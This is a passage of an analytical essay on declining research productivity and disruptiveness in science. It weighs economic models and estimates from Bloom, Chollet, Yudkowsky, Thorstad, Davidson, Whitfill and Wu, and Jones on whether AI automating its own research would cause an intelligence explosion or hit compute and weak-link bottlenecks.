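Here $F$ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, $B$ is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and $R$ is the number that cite only its references. Suppose that over the next five years six papers cite only the paper, two cite both, and two cite only the references. The paper's score is then (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a low score doesn't mean that work is unimportant. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62 and a 1965 paper by Kohn and Sham on calculating electronic structure scores −0.22, but both led to Nobel prizes.

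The average score fell in every field. The table shows the fields with the smallest and largest percentage falls.

| Field | Period | Average score at start | Average score at end | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, social sciences | 1945–2010 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 92% |
| Papers, physical sciences | 1945–2010 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Patents, computers and communications | 1980–2010 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 79% |
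| Patents, drugs and medical | 1980–2010 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 92% |

The number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed almost constant. Average disruptiveness fell because the number of others grew so much.

### The missing references

*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) argues that the decline comes from gaps in the databases. If the database were missing the reference list of the paper in the example above, all eight papers that cite it would count towards $F$, and its score would be 8/8 = 1. Any paper with no recorded references gets the maximum score as soon as somebody cites it.

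One of the original graphs omitted about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with a score of 1 because of a bug in the plotting software, though the calculations included them. Holst and colleagues checked 100 papers and 100 patents that had a score of 1 and no recorded references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references. Missing references have become rarer in the data, so average scores would have fallen even if science hadn't changed. When they removed everything with a score of 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents. That test removes too much, because it also excludes any work whose score was correct. But when they removed only patents with no recorded references, the decline for patents shrank by a similar amount.

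Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the critics had mostly used a worse database, SciSciNet, which has about three times as many works with no references as Web of Science, the database used in the original study. Of the 100 papers the critics checked, 48 were also in Web of Science, which had references for 45 of them. Park, Leahey and Funk also reanalyzed the original data using the critics' own statistical adjustment for works without references. Disruptiveness scores still fell, by 0.082 for papers and 0.155 for patents, and both declines were statistically significant.

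With millions of papers, almost any change is statistically significant, so its size matters more. Park and colleagues point out that the adjusted decline of 0.082 is about the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. That gap is less impressive than it sounds, because most papers score close to zero and a small change moves a paper past many others. Unadjusted scores fell by 0.48 in the social sciences and 0.36 in the physical sciences, so only about a fifth of the original decline in papers remains after adjustment. For patents, about half remains. The comparison is rough, since the adjustment also allows for changes in citation habits, but it suggests that the critics are right about most of the decline in papers and that Park and colleagues are right that some of it remains.

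Nature published the critique and a reply on 12 August 2026. The critique's title now says that gaps in the data "can partially drive" the decline, a weaker claim than in 2024. Holst's university, VUB in Brussels, still said that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, but added that this doesn't show science is becoming more groundbreaking. Park's business school, INSEAD, said that a fifth of the works in the critics' sample were things like editorials, obituaries and children's books rather than research. The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* reported that the two sides still disagreed about whether the critics had correctly reconstructed the Web of Science analysis.

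The Economist described another objection, from Alexander Petersen and colleagues, who argue that average disruptiveness scores should fall simply because there is more and more work to cite. By their calculations, disruptiveness may have risen between 2005 and 2015. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) contradicts the pessimistic view of patents, finding that the number of highly disruptive ones has grown since 1980, especially in information technology.

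On the other side, *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Three of its five authors also wrote the 2023 paper, and many of the studies rely on the same few databases, so the list is weaker evidence than 105 independent studies would be. The studies that don't use citations are more helpful. One analysed the text of US patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others found declines in mobile phones, Brazilian forró music and Japanese woodblock prints. The phone study is better evidence about a product's life cycle than about innovation in general, since a company's first phones naturally differ most from what came before.

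### What disruption reveals about causes

Park and colleagues argued that their results are evidence against exhaustion, because different fields are unlikely to run out of easy discoveries at the same rate. This argument is weaker now, since missing references could produce a similar decline in every field. Their evidence on the burden of knowledge was mixed. As a field's stock of work grew, its papers became more disruptive but its patents became less disruptive.

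Park and his co-authors attribute part of the decline in disruptiveness to researchers using a narrower range of earlier work. Researchers increasingly cite the same popular papers, older papers and their own papers, and all three habits are associated with lower disruption scores. They might do this because they can't keep up with the literature, a burden of knowledge, or because institutions make familiar topics better for their careers. Park and his co-authors recommend remedies for both problems, including year-long sabbaticals, rewards for quality over quantity, and long-term grants to people instead of projects.

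Wu and colleagues list more direct evidence about institutions. According to one study, peer review suppresses work that departs from accepted ideas. In another, Jurowetzki and colleagues followed 143,000 AI researchers and found that those who moved from universities to companies went on to publish less disruptive work, though this may be because companies keep their best ideas secret. Wu and colleagues conclude that nobody has established a single main cause.

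### What would help

The cause of a slowdown matters a great deal if machines take over research. Jones's argument depends on people being unable to pass their knowledge directly to someone else, but anyone with the files can copy a trained AI system. If the burden of knowledge is the main problem, AI systems could therefore avoid much of it. If the main problem is that the easier discoveries are running out, AI systems would also find each new discovery harder than the last, and would have to compensate with numbers or speed. If institutions are to blame, the effect of AI would depend largely on whether the same committees choose what the machines work on.

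The table treats each cause as if it were the only one, although all three could be operating at once.

| Cause | More researchers | Faster-learning researchers | Better institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion | Help, but each adds less, so their number has to keep growing | Help little, because the remaining discoveries are still hard | Help a little, by moving people to newer fields |
| Burden of knowledge | Help, but they need more training and larger teams | Help most, because they reach the frontier sooner and can master more of it | Help somewhat, through better training and easier collaboration |
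| Cautious institutions | Help little, because they face the same incentives | Help little, because learning is not what holds them back | Help most, by rewarding risky work |

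## What falling research productivity implies for an intelligence explosion

AI systems that improve their successors could do so faster and faster, or more and more slowly if each discovery takes more work than the last. Which happens depends on how fast research gets harder and how fast each improvement adds to the amount of research.

### Chollet's argument from slow science

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, thinks that science advances at a roughly constant pace even though its resources have grown exponentially. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he cites estimates that the number of scientists doubled about every 50 years between 1500 and 1900, then rose about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century. Yet he judges that physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940. His explanation is that the easy discoveries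 run out.

He supported this with a small simulation of 100 possible discoveries, each of random importance and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrived one after another, and each spent a fixed amount of effort to score as many points as possible. On average the first researcher scored 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246.

Chollet then imagined an AI that works on its own design, where each discovery is less important than the last by a constant factor. Each discovery makes the AI faster, but the total gain is finite. If every discovery is half as important as the one before, for example, they can never add up to more than twice the first. The AI's speed therefore levels off while its discoveries keep shrinking, so its progress fades towards zero.

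That result depends on the constant factor, which Chollet's simulation doesn't support. The score fell by 61 percent from the first researcher to the second, but by only 21 percent from the second to the third. Chollet also allowed that progress could be exponential for a while if many big discoveries remained. That might be long enough to take AI far beyond human ability. He told readers to treat the model as "something you've read on a random blog".

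In 2017 François Chollet returned to the subject in an essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute), quoted much of it in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet argued that civilisation already improves itself, because people use their tools to make better tools, and that it has still produced only linear progress. He said that when one part of a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks. One of his examples was, in effect, the burden of knowledge. He later repeated the point about bottlenecks in AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, though he agreed that self-improvement is real and can speed up any kind of problem-solving.

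Yudkowsky replied that world GDP has grown exponentially, so feedback doesn't always lead to linear growth. He broadly agreed that recent science had been linear, but blamed bureaucracy and doubted that the burden of knowledge would slow AI in the same way. He accepted that bottlenecks would cancel out most of any increase in speed. He guessed that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster than people, progress might be 50 times faster.

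The GDP figures refute Chollet's claim that no complex system grows exponentially. But they are not evidence of an intelligence explosion, because GDP grew at a steady or falling rate while the number of researchers rose fast.

### Thorstad's fishing pond

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants that machines might have general intelligence and might approach the human level. He disputes only how fast they would improve after that. The hypothesis he rejects requires machine intelligence to keep accelerating until it exceeds the average human's by orders of magnitude, so a short burst of acceleration would not be enough.

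He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. His examples include new drugs, where US approvals per billion dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. In agriculture, rich countries raised research spending by more than 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields dropped by 15 percent.

One reply is that machines would be better than people at finding new ideas. Thorstad agrees that they would cope better with the burden of knowledge, but says that the depletion of easy ideas is "a feature of problems, not agents". This is a good argument against the view that AI would escape diminishing returns altogether. But better researchers can still make discoveries faster for a time, even as ideas get harder to find.

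His other reasons for doubt include bottlenecks and physical limits. If nine tenths of a process can run infinitely fast and the last tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. New chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are already about ten atoms wide.

Thorstad concludes that even a slow decline in research productivity would add up to a very large one over many rounds of self-improvement. But the number of machine researchers could also grow with each round, so the decline has to be weighed against that growth.

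### Yudkowsky's returns on reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) had already set out the case for an explosion in terms of such a comparison. He asks whether an AI that improves itself gains enough ability from each improvement to make the next one larger or faster. He illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron produced an average of $k$ new ones. The reaction levelled off when $k$ was below 1 and doubled every two minutes when $k$ was 1.0006.

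In his terms, self-improvement could "fizzle", burn steadily like the world economy, or explode. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* allows for a similar range of outcomes, including one in which AI merely multiplies the speed of progress.

Yudkowsky knew the evidence for stagnation and cited Cowen's figures. He suspected that exponentially growing investment was producing a constant amount of progress each year in many sciences, though he thought this was because new researchers lowered the average contribution. His main argument was that people had made every discovery so far with brains of essentially the same design. They could not use what they learned to make their brains larger or faster, but he argued that an AI could use what it learned to expand or speed up its own.

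He also drew on human evolution. People have about four times as much cortex as chimpanzees and achieve much more than four times as much with it. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans also did not take ten times as long as the step before it, as it might have if better brains were getting exponentially harder to produce. But natural selection works so differently from engineering that this is weak evidence about how hard AI researchers would find the next improvement.

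Yudkowsky's argument about chips is more direct. Suppose chips double in speed every 18 months when human engineers design them. If the engineers were programs running on those chips, the first doubling would make them think twice as fast, so the next would take nine months, and the one after that four and a half. These times add up to 36 months, by which point the speed would be infinite. Yudkowsky didn't believe this result, but he did think faster engineers would improve chips faster.

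Yudkowsky once raised a version of this point with Kurzweil, whose chart showed Moore's law continuing on schedule long after computers had surpassed the human brain. Kurzweil seemed to suggest that chips might get harder to improve at exactly the same rate as machines got better at improving them. Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect such a coincidence.

### A model of research that gets harder

An equation at the end of the working paper by Bloom and colleagues allows a more exact comparison. With one parameter added, $\lambda$, it is

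$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = c\,S^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

As before, $A$ is the level of a technology and $S$ is research effort, while $c$ is a constant.

The parameter $\lambda$ describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress at a given moment. If $\lambda$ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is below 1, the rate less than doubles, because some of their work overlaps.

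The parameter $\beta$ describes how quickly research gets harder as the technology improves. Each time $A$ doubles, research productivity falls by a factor of $2^\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0, it doesn't fall, and if $\beta$ is 1, it halves.

Suppose that research effort grows at a rate $n$. The technology can grow at a steady rate $g$ only if the right side of the equation stays constant. $S^\lambda$ grows at the rate $\lambda n$ and $A^{-\beta}$ shrinks at the rate $\beta g$, so the two must cancel:

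$$\lambda n = \beta g \quad\Rightarrow\quad g = \frac{\lambda n}{\beta}$$

A higher $\beta$ therefore slows growth but doesn't end it, as long as research effort keeps expanding. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation*, a draft essay, argues that people outside academic economics have misunderstood the study by Bloom and his co-authors. The working paper estimates $\beta$ at 3.4 for the whole US economy. Research effort has grown by 4.3 percent a year since the 1930s, so with $\lambda$ at 1 the formula gives growth of about 1.3 percent a year.

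A one-time expansion of research has a smaller effect. If the number of researchers suddenly rose tenfold and then went on growing at its old rate, technology would at first grow ten times as fast. Its growth would then gradually slow to the old rate, leaving technology at about twice the level it would otherwise have reached.

The ratio $\lambda/\beta$ is the returns to research, $r$, or how many times the technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. If $\lambda$ is 1 and $R$ is all the research done so far, the equation implies that $A^\beta$ is proportional to $R$ once $R$ is large, so $A$ is proportional to $R^{1/\beta}$. Doubling $R$ then multiplies $A$ by $2^{1/\beta}$, which is $1/\beta$ doublings. For other values of $\lambda$, the number of doublings is $\lambda/\beta$ if research effort grows at a steady rate.

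The formula for steady growth also gives $r = g/n$, the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of the research behind it. For chips, the technology grows 35 percent a year and the research about 7 percent, so $r$ is about 5.

### When the researchers are machines

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, and that their number rises in proportion to $A$. If $A$ is the efficiency of AI software, for instance, doubling it lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Writing $S = mA$, where $m$ is a constant, gives

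$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = c\,m^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

If $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, $r$ is above 1 and the growth rate rises as $A$ rises, so progress accelerates. Growth is steady if $r$ is exactly 1, the coincidence that Kurzweil's schedule required. If $r$ is below 1, growth slows but never stops.

With this feedback, each doubling takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. The table uses the working paper's values of $\beta$ and sets $\lambda$ to 1. The last two columns give the length of each doubling as a multiple of the previous one.

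| Case | β | r | Fixed number of researchers | Researchers in proportion to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 3.4 | 0.29 | 10.6 | 5.3 |
| Sales of listed companies | 1.1 | 0.91 | 2.1 | 1.07 |
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 5 | 1.15 | 0.57 |

If the first doubling took a year, then with the economy-wide $\beta$ the second would take more than five years, the third 28 years and the fourth nearly 150. With the $\beta$ for chips, the second would take seven months and the third four months, and the formula would reach infinity after two years and four months. The contrast doesn't depend on the exact estimate for the economy, since even with a $\beta$ of 3.1 each doubling would take 4.3 times as long as the last.

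These calculations rest on a very stylised assumption and don't predict what AI will do. Doubling the productivity of the whole economy, for instance, would not necessarily double the number of AI researchers. Chips have improved much faster than the economy, and the number of AI researchers could grow with them. If that number grew by 35 percent a year, the old pace of Moore's law, and AI could do every kind of research, growth in economy-wide technology would settle at about 10 percent a year with $\beta$ at 3.4. That growth would be steady rather than explosive, but far faster than any rich country has sustained.

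### Both arguments in the model

Thorstad's point about compounding holds for the whole economy but fails for chips. With $\beta$ at 0.2, research productivity falls by 13 percent with each doubling. After ten doublings, it is a quarter of what it was, but there are 1,024 times as many researchers, so the technology is growing 256 times as fast. In this model, a compounding decline in research productivity can't prevent an explosion if the number of researchers compounds faster.

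The same problem affects Thorstad's criticism of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom considered a case in which the effort needed for each extra unit of intelligence falls in inverse proportion to the intelligence already reached. In the model, this means $\beta$ is 0. Bostrom justified the assumption by supposing that computers had doubled in power every 18 months with a roughly constant amount of research. Thorstad rightly objects that the research behind chips rose 18-fold.

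But taking that rise into account only increases $\beta$ from 0 to 0.2. Yudkowsky's example also ignores the growth in research. Including it would increase the total time for the doublings from 36 months to 42.

Thorstad's argument therefore depends on his further claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Transistors per chip rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites research showing that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. However, each 400-point gain in those ratings multiplies the odds of winning by about ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds.

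The model also does not require each machine to get smarter, since better chips could run more copies of the same AI researcher. These copies might duplicate one another's work, but human researchers do too, so the historical value of $r$ already allows for some duplication. If copies of one AI think more alike than people do, $r$ would be lower than its historical value.

Yudkowsky also overstates his case when he claims that if difficulty rose regularly and steeply enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers could have made only slower-than-exponential progress, which is not what happened. That would be true if the number of engineers had stayed the same, but it grew. With $\beta$ at 3.4, a growing research workforce makes steady exponential progress, but machines that took over the work would slow down in the model above. Past exponential growth is therefore not enough to show that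 an explosion would follow.

Yudkowsky's argument is stronger for chips, which, as he noted about Intel, improved much faster than the research behind them grew. But $\beta$ may not stay at 0.2, an estimate that covers 1971 to 2014. Research could get harder more quickly as transistors approach the size of atoms. Thorstad makes a similar objection to the philosopher David Chalmers, who supported his case for an explosion by citing the large gap between what Alan Turing and an average person could design. That comparison comes from the first years of computing, when most of the easy discoveries were still available. If $r$ started above 1 and later fell below it, progress would accelerate for a time and then slow down, and how far AI got would depend on the number of doublings before the slowdown.

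Programmers can improve AI software without building a factory, so neither the economy nor the chip industry is a close match for it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimates that this software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which would put $r$ above 1.

### When machines also produce the goods

The discussion so far has covered only machines that do research. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, 2019; first circulated in 2017) also covers machines that produce goods and services.

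Their mildest case is partial automation, in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human research tasks each year. A fixed number of researchers can then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which has the same effect as hiring more of them. If automation is worth an extra 5 percent of researchers a year, then with $\beta$ at 3.4 technology grows by about 1.5 percent a year. This growth is steady and no longer depends on a growing population.

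Growth can accelerate if machines take over all production of goods. This is the limit of Nordhaus's second route to a singularity. Output then grows at the rate of technological progress, plus the rate at which reinvestment adds machines, minus the rate at which they wear out. Suppose that technology improves by 1 percent a year, each machine initially produces a third of its value annually, people reinvest 30 percent of output, and 5 percent of machines wear out each year. Output grows by 1 + 10 − 5 = 6 percent. About 70 years later, technology has doubled, so each machine produces twice as much and output grows by 1 + 20 − 5 = 16 percent. The growth rate keeps rising even though technology still improves by 1 percent a year. Aghion and his co-authors call this a "Type I" explosion, in which growth rises without limit but is finite at any date. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite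 by a definite date.

Reinvestment also helps research, because a richer economy can buy more machine researchers. A simplified version of their models shows how much this matters. Let $\alpha$ be capital's share of income, assume that it stays constant, and let the number of machine researchers grow in proportion to capital. Better technology raises output, which pays for more capital, which raises output again. If technology grows at a steady rate $g$ and the number of human workers is constant, capital therefore grows at $g/(1-\alpha)$, and so does research effort. Growth accelerates if this outpaces the rising difficulty of research:

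$$\frac{\lambda g}{1-\alpha} > \beta g \quad\Rightarrow\quad r > 1-\alpha$$

If people do all the work of producing goods, $\alpha$ is 0 and $r$ must exceed 1, as before. If capital's share is 40 percent, roughly what Nordhaus found for 2015, $r$ only has to exceed 0.6. As production approaches full automation, the threshold falls towards zero.

The assumption of a constant share favours an explosion, because more machines can then always make up for a shortage of workers. Aghion, Jones and Jones think it more natural to assume that tasks depend on one another. The tasks that still need people are then "weak links", and extra machines add less and less until machines can do those tasks too. The formula also leaves out the extra energy and raw materials that more machines need.

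Falling research productivity therefore makes an explosion harder to achieve but doesn't rule one out. If $r$ is 0.29, the estimate for the whole economy, automating research would not be enough. Capital's share of income would also have to rise above 71 percent, which would mean that machines had taken over much of the work of producing goods and services.

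## Measured returns and bottlenecks when AI does the research

If AI systems did all the research on their own software, progress would keep accelerating as long as $r$, the returns to research, was above 1 and nothing else held it back. The previous section put $r$ at about 5 for chips and 0.3 for the whole US economy. Most estimates for software lie between the two.

### Estimates for software

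The most detailed record comes from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) measured Stockfish's progress by how much less computation it needed to play at a given strength, and research effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day.

They estimated $r$ at about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which is too close to 1 to rule out acceleration. Even at 0.83, progress would slow only gradually. If research effort grew in proportion to the program's efficiency, each doubling would take about 6 percent longer than the one before.

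The previous section's shortcut, dividing a technology's growth rate by the growth rate of the research behind it, gives an $r$ of 2.4 for Stockfish. But the shortcut works only if growth is steady, and Stockfish was improving at a rate it couldn't sustain. With $r$ at 0.83 and testing growing by 23 percent a year, the program could have sustained improvement of only about 19 percent a year. It actually improved by 55 percent a year, partly because of a jump in 2020, when the developers added a neural network.

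For each of four other kinds of software, the researchers had only one figure for total progress. They combined that figure with a very broad initial guess about $r$, and measured research effort by the number of people who had published on the subject.

| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Middle estimate of r | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
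| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs that check whether logical conditions can all hold at once) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming (finding the best use of limited resources) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

All four middle estimates are above 1, but the whole range is above 1 only for SAT solvers, and the progress figure for that field is very rough. Erdil and colleagues derived it by combining the two-year doubling time of Moore's law with a statement in another paper that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware.

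Whom you count as a researcher can matter as much as the statistics. Suppose a program becomes 16 times as efficient, which is four doublings, while its team grows tenfold and the wider field doubles. The shortcut gives an $r$ of 1.2 if you count only the team and 4 if you count the whole field.

For AI software, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded in the Forethought report that $r$ is probably above 1. This is not independent confirmation, because both reports draw heavily on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, according to the follow-up study *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*.

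Such estimates also involve a lot of judgement. In an online comment, Davidson lowered his middle estimate to about 3 because researchers had been getting more computing power as well as more colleagues. He then argued for lowering it further, because each increase in hardware scale may have given researchers new easy discoveries to make, and AI systems that improved only their software would get no new hardware.

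### Researchers and computers grew together

AI companies hired more researchers and bought more chips at the same time, so it is hard to tell which produced the progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses rough figures in which software efficiency, staff and computing power for experiments all triple every year. Dividing growth in efficiency by growth in research inputs gives an $r$ of 1, whatever weight each input gets.

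But the weights matter a great deal if only the number of researchers can grow. Suppose progress depends on researchers $L$ and computing power for experiments $E$:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = c\,L^{a}E^{b}A^{-\beta}$$

If all three quantities grow at the same rate, then $a+b=\beta$. With hardware fixed, the returns to adding researchers are $a/\beta$. If only researchers contribute to progress, $b$ is zero and the returns are 1. If researchers and hardware contribute equally, the returns are 0.5, and automated research on existing computers would slow down. Both cases are consistent with the same historical growth rates.

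A similar problem affects the economy-wide estimate. In the US data that Bloom and his co-authors used, research effort and TFP rose almost in parallel. Erdil and colleagues calculated that, as a result, the 67 years of data held about as much information as three independent observations for separating the effect of more research from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. They could not reject, at the usual significance level, the hypothesis that research had no effect on TFP. If research did have an effect, $r$ was about 0.25, close to the earlier estimate, but the data alone provide little evidence that it did.

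### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers usually have to run experiments on computers to find out whether an idea works. If a laboratory's chips are already fully occupied, adding a million more AI researchers might mostly lengthen the queue of ideas to test.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which Nordhaus used to study how easily information could replace other things. Here it measures how easily a laboratory can use more thinking in place of more computing. If wages rise 10 percent relative to the price of computing, the laboratory increases its computing power per researcher by about 21 percent when $\sigma$ is 2, but only about 5 percent when it is 0.5.

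Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also by Davidson, uses a standard formula to show what follows. With labour and experimental computing both set to 1 today and given equal weight, the speed of progress is

$$F=\left[\tfrac12E^{\rho}+\tfrac12L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

If $\sigma$ is below 1 and $E$ stays fixed, progress can be at most $2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$ times as fast as today. The table applies the formula to different numbers of equally able researchers.

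| Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 10 times the researchers | Speed with 1,000 times | Speed with an unlimited number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |

The research organisation Epoch AI cited an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing, which would limit the speed-up to about sixfold. Because ideas get harder to find, progress would slow again once the speed-up neared that limit.

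Davidson gives several reasons to expect a higher elasticity in AI research. Studies of manufacturing cover small changes in the ratio of workers to machines, not thousandfold ones. They also measure the effect of adding workers rather than making them cleverer or faster. An AI researcher could use its time to design better or smaller experiments, and more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments.

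A sceptic could answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models count, and that these grow as the models do. Davidson replies that the world can run fewer such experiments than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of computing power. If such large experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed. This is good evidence against a complete bottleneck, but a partial one could have gone unnoticed while laboratories were hiring so many researchers.

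He thinks $\sigma$ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, partly because he finds it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold. That judgment is an intuition informed by conversations with AI researchers. He also says the exact value within this range matters little early on, but the table already shows a threefold difference at 1,000 times the researchers. He puts the chance of an explosion despite the bottleneck at 10 to 40 percent, defining an explosion as software gains worth a 100,000-fold increase in training computation within a year, without new hardware.

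The computing power available for training may be a bottleneck too. Cunningham and colleagues cite research showing that many improvements in algorithms have helped large models more than small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, capability equals computing power times the smaller of software quality and computing power. With computing power at 10, raising software quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing more until the laboratory gets more computing power.

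### Why the same data give opposite answers

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) provides the only direct estimates of the elasticity for AI companies. It uses 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek) in one year, and compares changes in computing power per employee with changes in the wage relative to the price of computing.

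The price of a computation fell sharply relative to wages, and companies used so much more computing power that its share of their spending rose. This happens when computing power and labor are good substitutes, and the estimated elasticity of substitution between them was 2.58.

Whitfill and Wu then assumed that research progress depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet spending still shifted towards experiments. This suggests that companies could not replace them with more researchers. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

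Whitfill and Wu show that when $\sigma$ is below 1, software progress can keep accelerating without more hardware only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They find that implausible, since even a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion.

Neither estimate is reliable. The companies didn't publish how much computing power they used for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of what they used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. A later estimate, cited by Cunningham and his co-authors, is that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing that year and final training runs only 10 percent. Using the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio never changed, but assuming a constant ratio also fixes the number of large experiments each company could run. The second estimate is meant to measure the response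 of that number, which the data hold constant.

The first estimate also depends on how computing prices are calculated. When the two economists used a different method, the estimate fell to 0.89, slightly below the dividing line of 1. They describe this result as qualitatively similar to the others, although it would imply a hard limit if it were exact.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that better evidence is most likely to come from experiments. A company could give randomly chosen teams more staff or more computing power and compare their progress. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest starting with a survey that asks research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

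### Weak links

Computing power is only one possible bottleneck. Charles Jones, who worked with Bloom on research productivity, applies the idea of bottlenecks to every task in the economy, much as Cowen did informally. When tasks are complements, each is worth little without the others, so the slowest one limits total output. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. The working-paper version, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), gives part of the reason. A computer can do a huge calculation almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which calculation to do and which hypothesis to test.

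Suppose a research project takes 90 hours of writing code and analysing data, and 10 hours of choosing the question and judging the results. If AI does the coding and analysis instantly and for free, and everyone on the team can do the remaining work, the team finishes ten projects in the time one used to take. This is the same tenfold limit Thorstad described. But if AI also takes over nine of the remaining ten hours, the team finishes 100 projects in that time.

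If only one senior researcher can do the last ten hours of work, and that person was already busy full time, automating the other 90 percent saves the laboratory money on wages but doesn't help the team finish more projects.

Growth can look ordinary for decades before it accelerates. If AI takes over two of the original 100 hours each year and the team can share the rest, output rises by about 2 percent in the first year. After 45 years only ten hours are left, and removing two of them raises output by 25 percent. Jones similarly expects rapid growth to require automating the vast majority of weak links, which delays the largest gains.

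Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, looked for the same pattern in US history. In their model, machines' productivity at a given task grew at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automating a task therefore helps mainly by making productivity at that task grow faster afterward. With a 3-point gap, a machine that starts out as productive as a worker is about twice as productive after 24 years. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, attributes around half of past economic growth to automation.

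Their forecasts for AI are modest. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that they expected output to be an extra 4 percent higher by 2040 and an explosion in growth to become detectable some time after 2100. That is about 0.3 percentage points a year through 2040, even less than Cowen's half point. Coey was describing an early draft, and a version from later that month still warned that the numbers might change. The larger uncertainty is whether the past is a good guide. Earlier machines mostly had to be designed for particular tasks, whereas one AI system can do many, so the remaining weak links could disappear faster than before.

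*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. Better technology lets AI do more work with the same chips and reduces the share of tasks that require people. If people must do 10 percent of the tasks and each 1 percent improvement in technology cuts that share by half a percent, doubling the level of technology cuts it to about 7 percent. Because the tasks are complementary, getting more AI work from the same chips would soon stop helping on its own, so the speed at which the human share shrinks matters more. The model leaves out bottlenecks in experiments.

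### How strong the feedback loop was in 2026

Cunningham, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and colleagues tried to calculate whether AI was already speeding up its own development enough to make the acceleration self-sustaining. This would mean that progress kept accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing.

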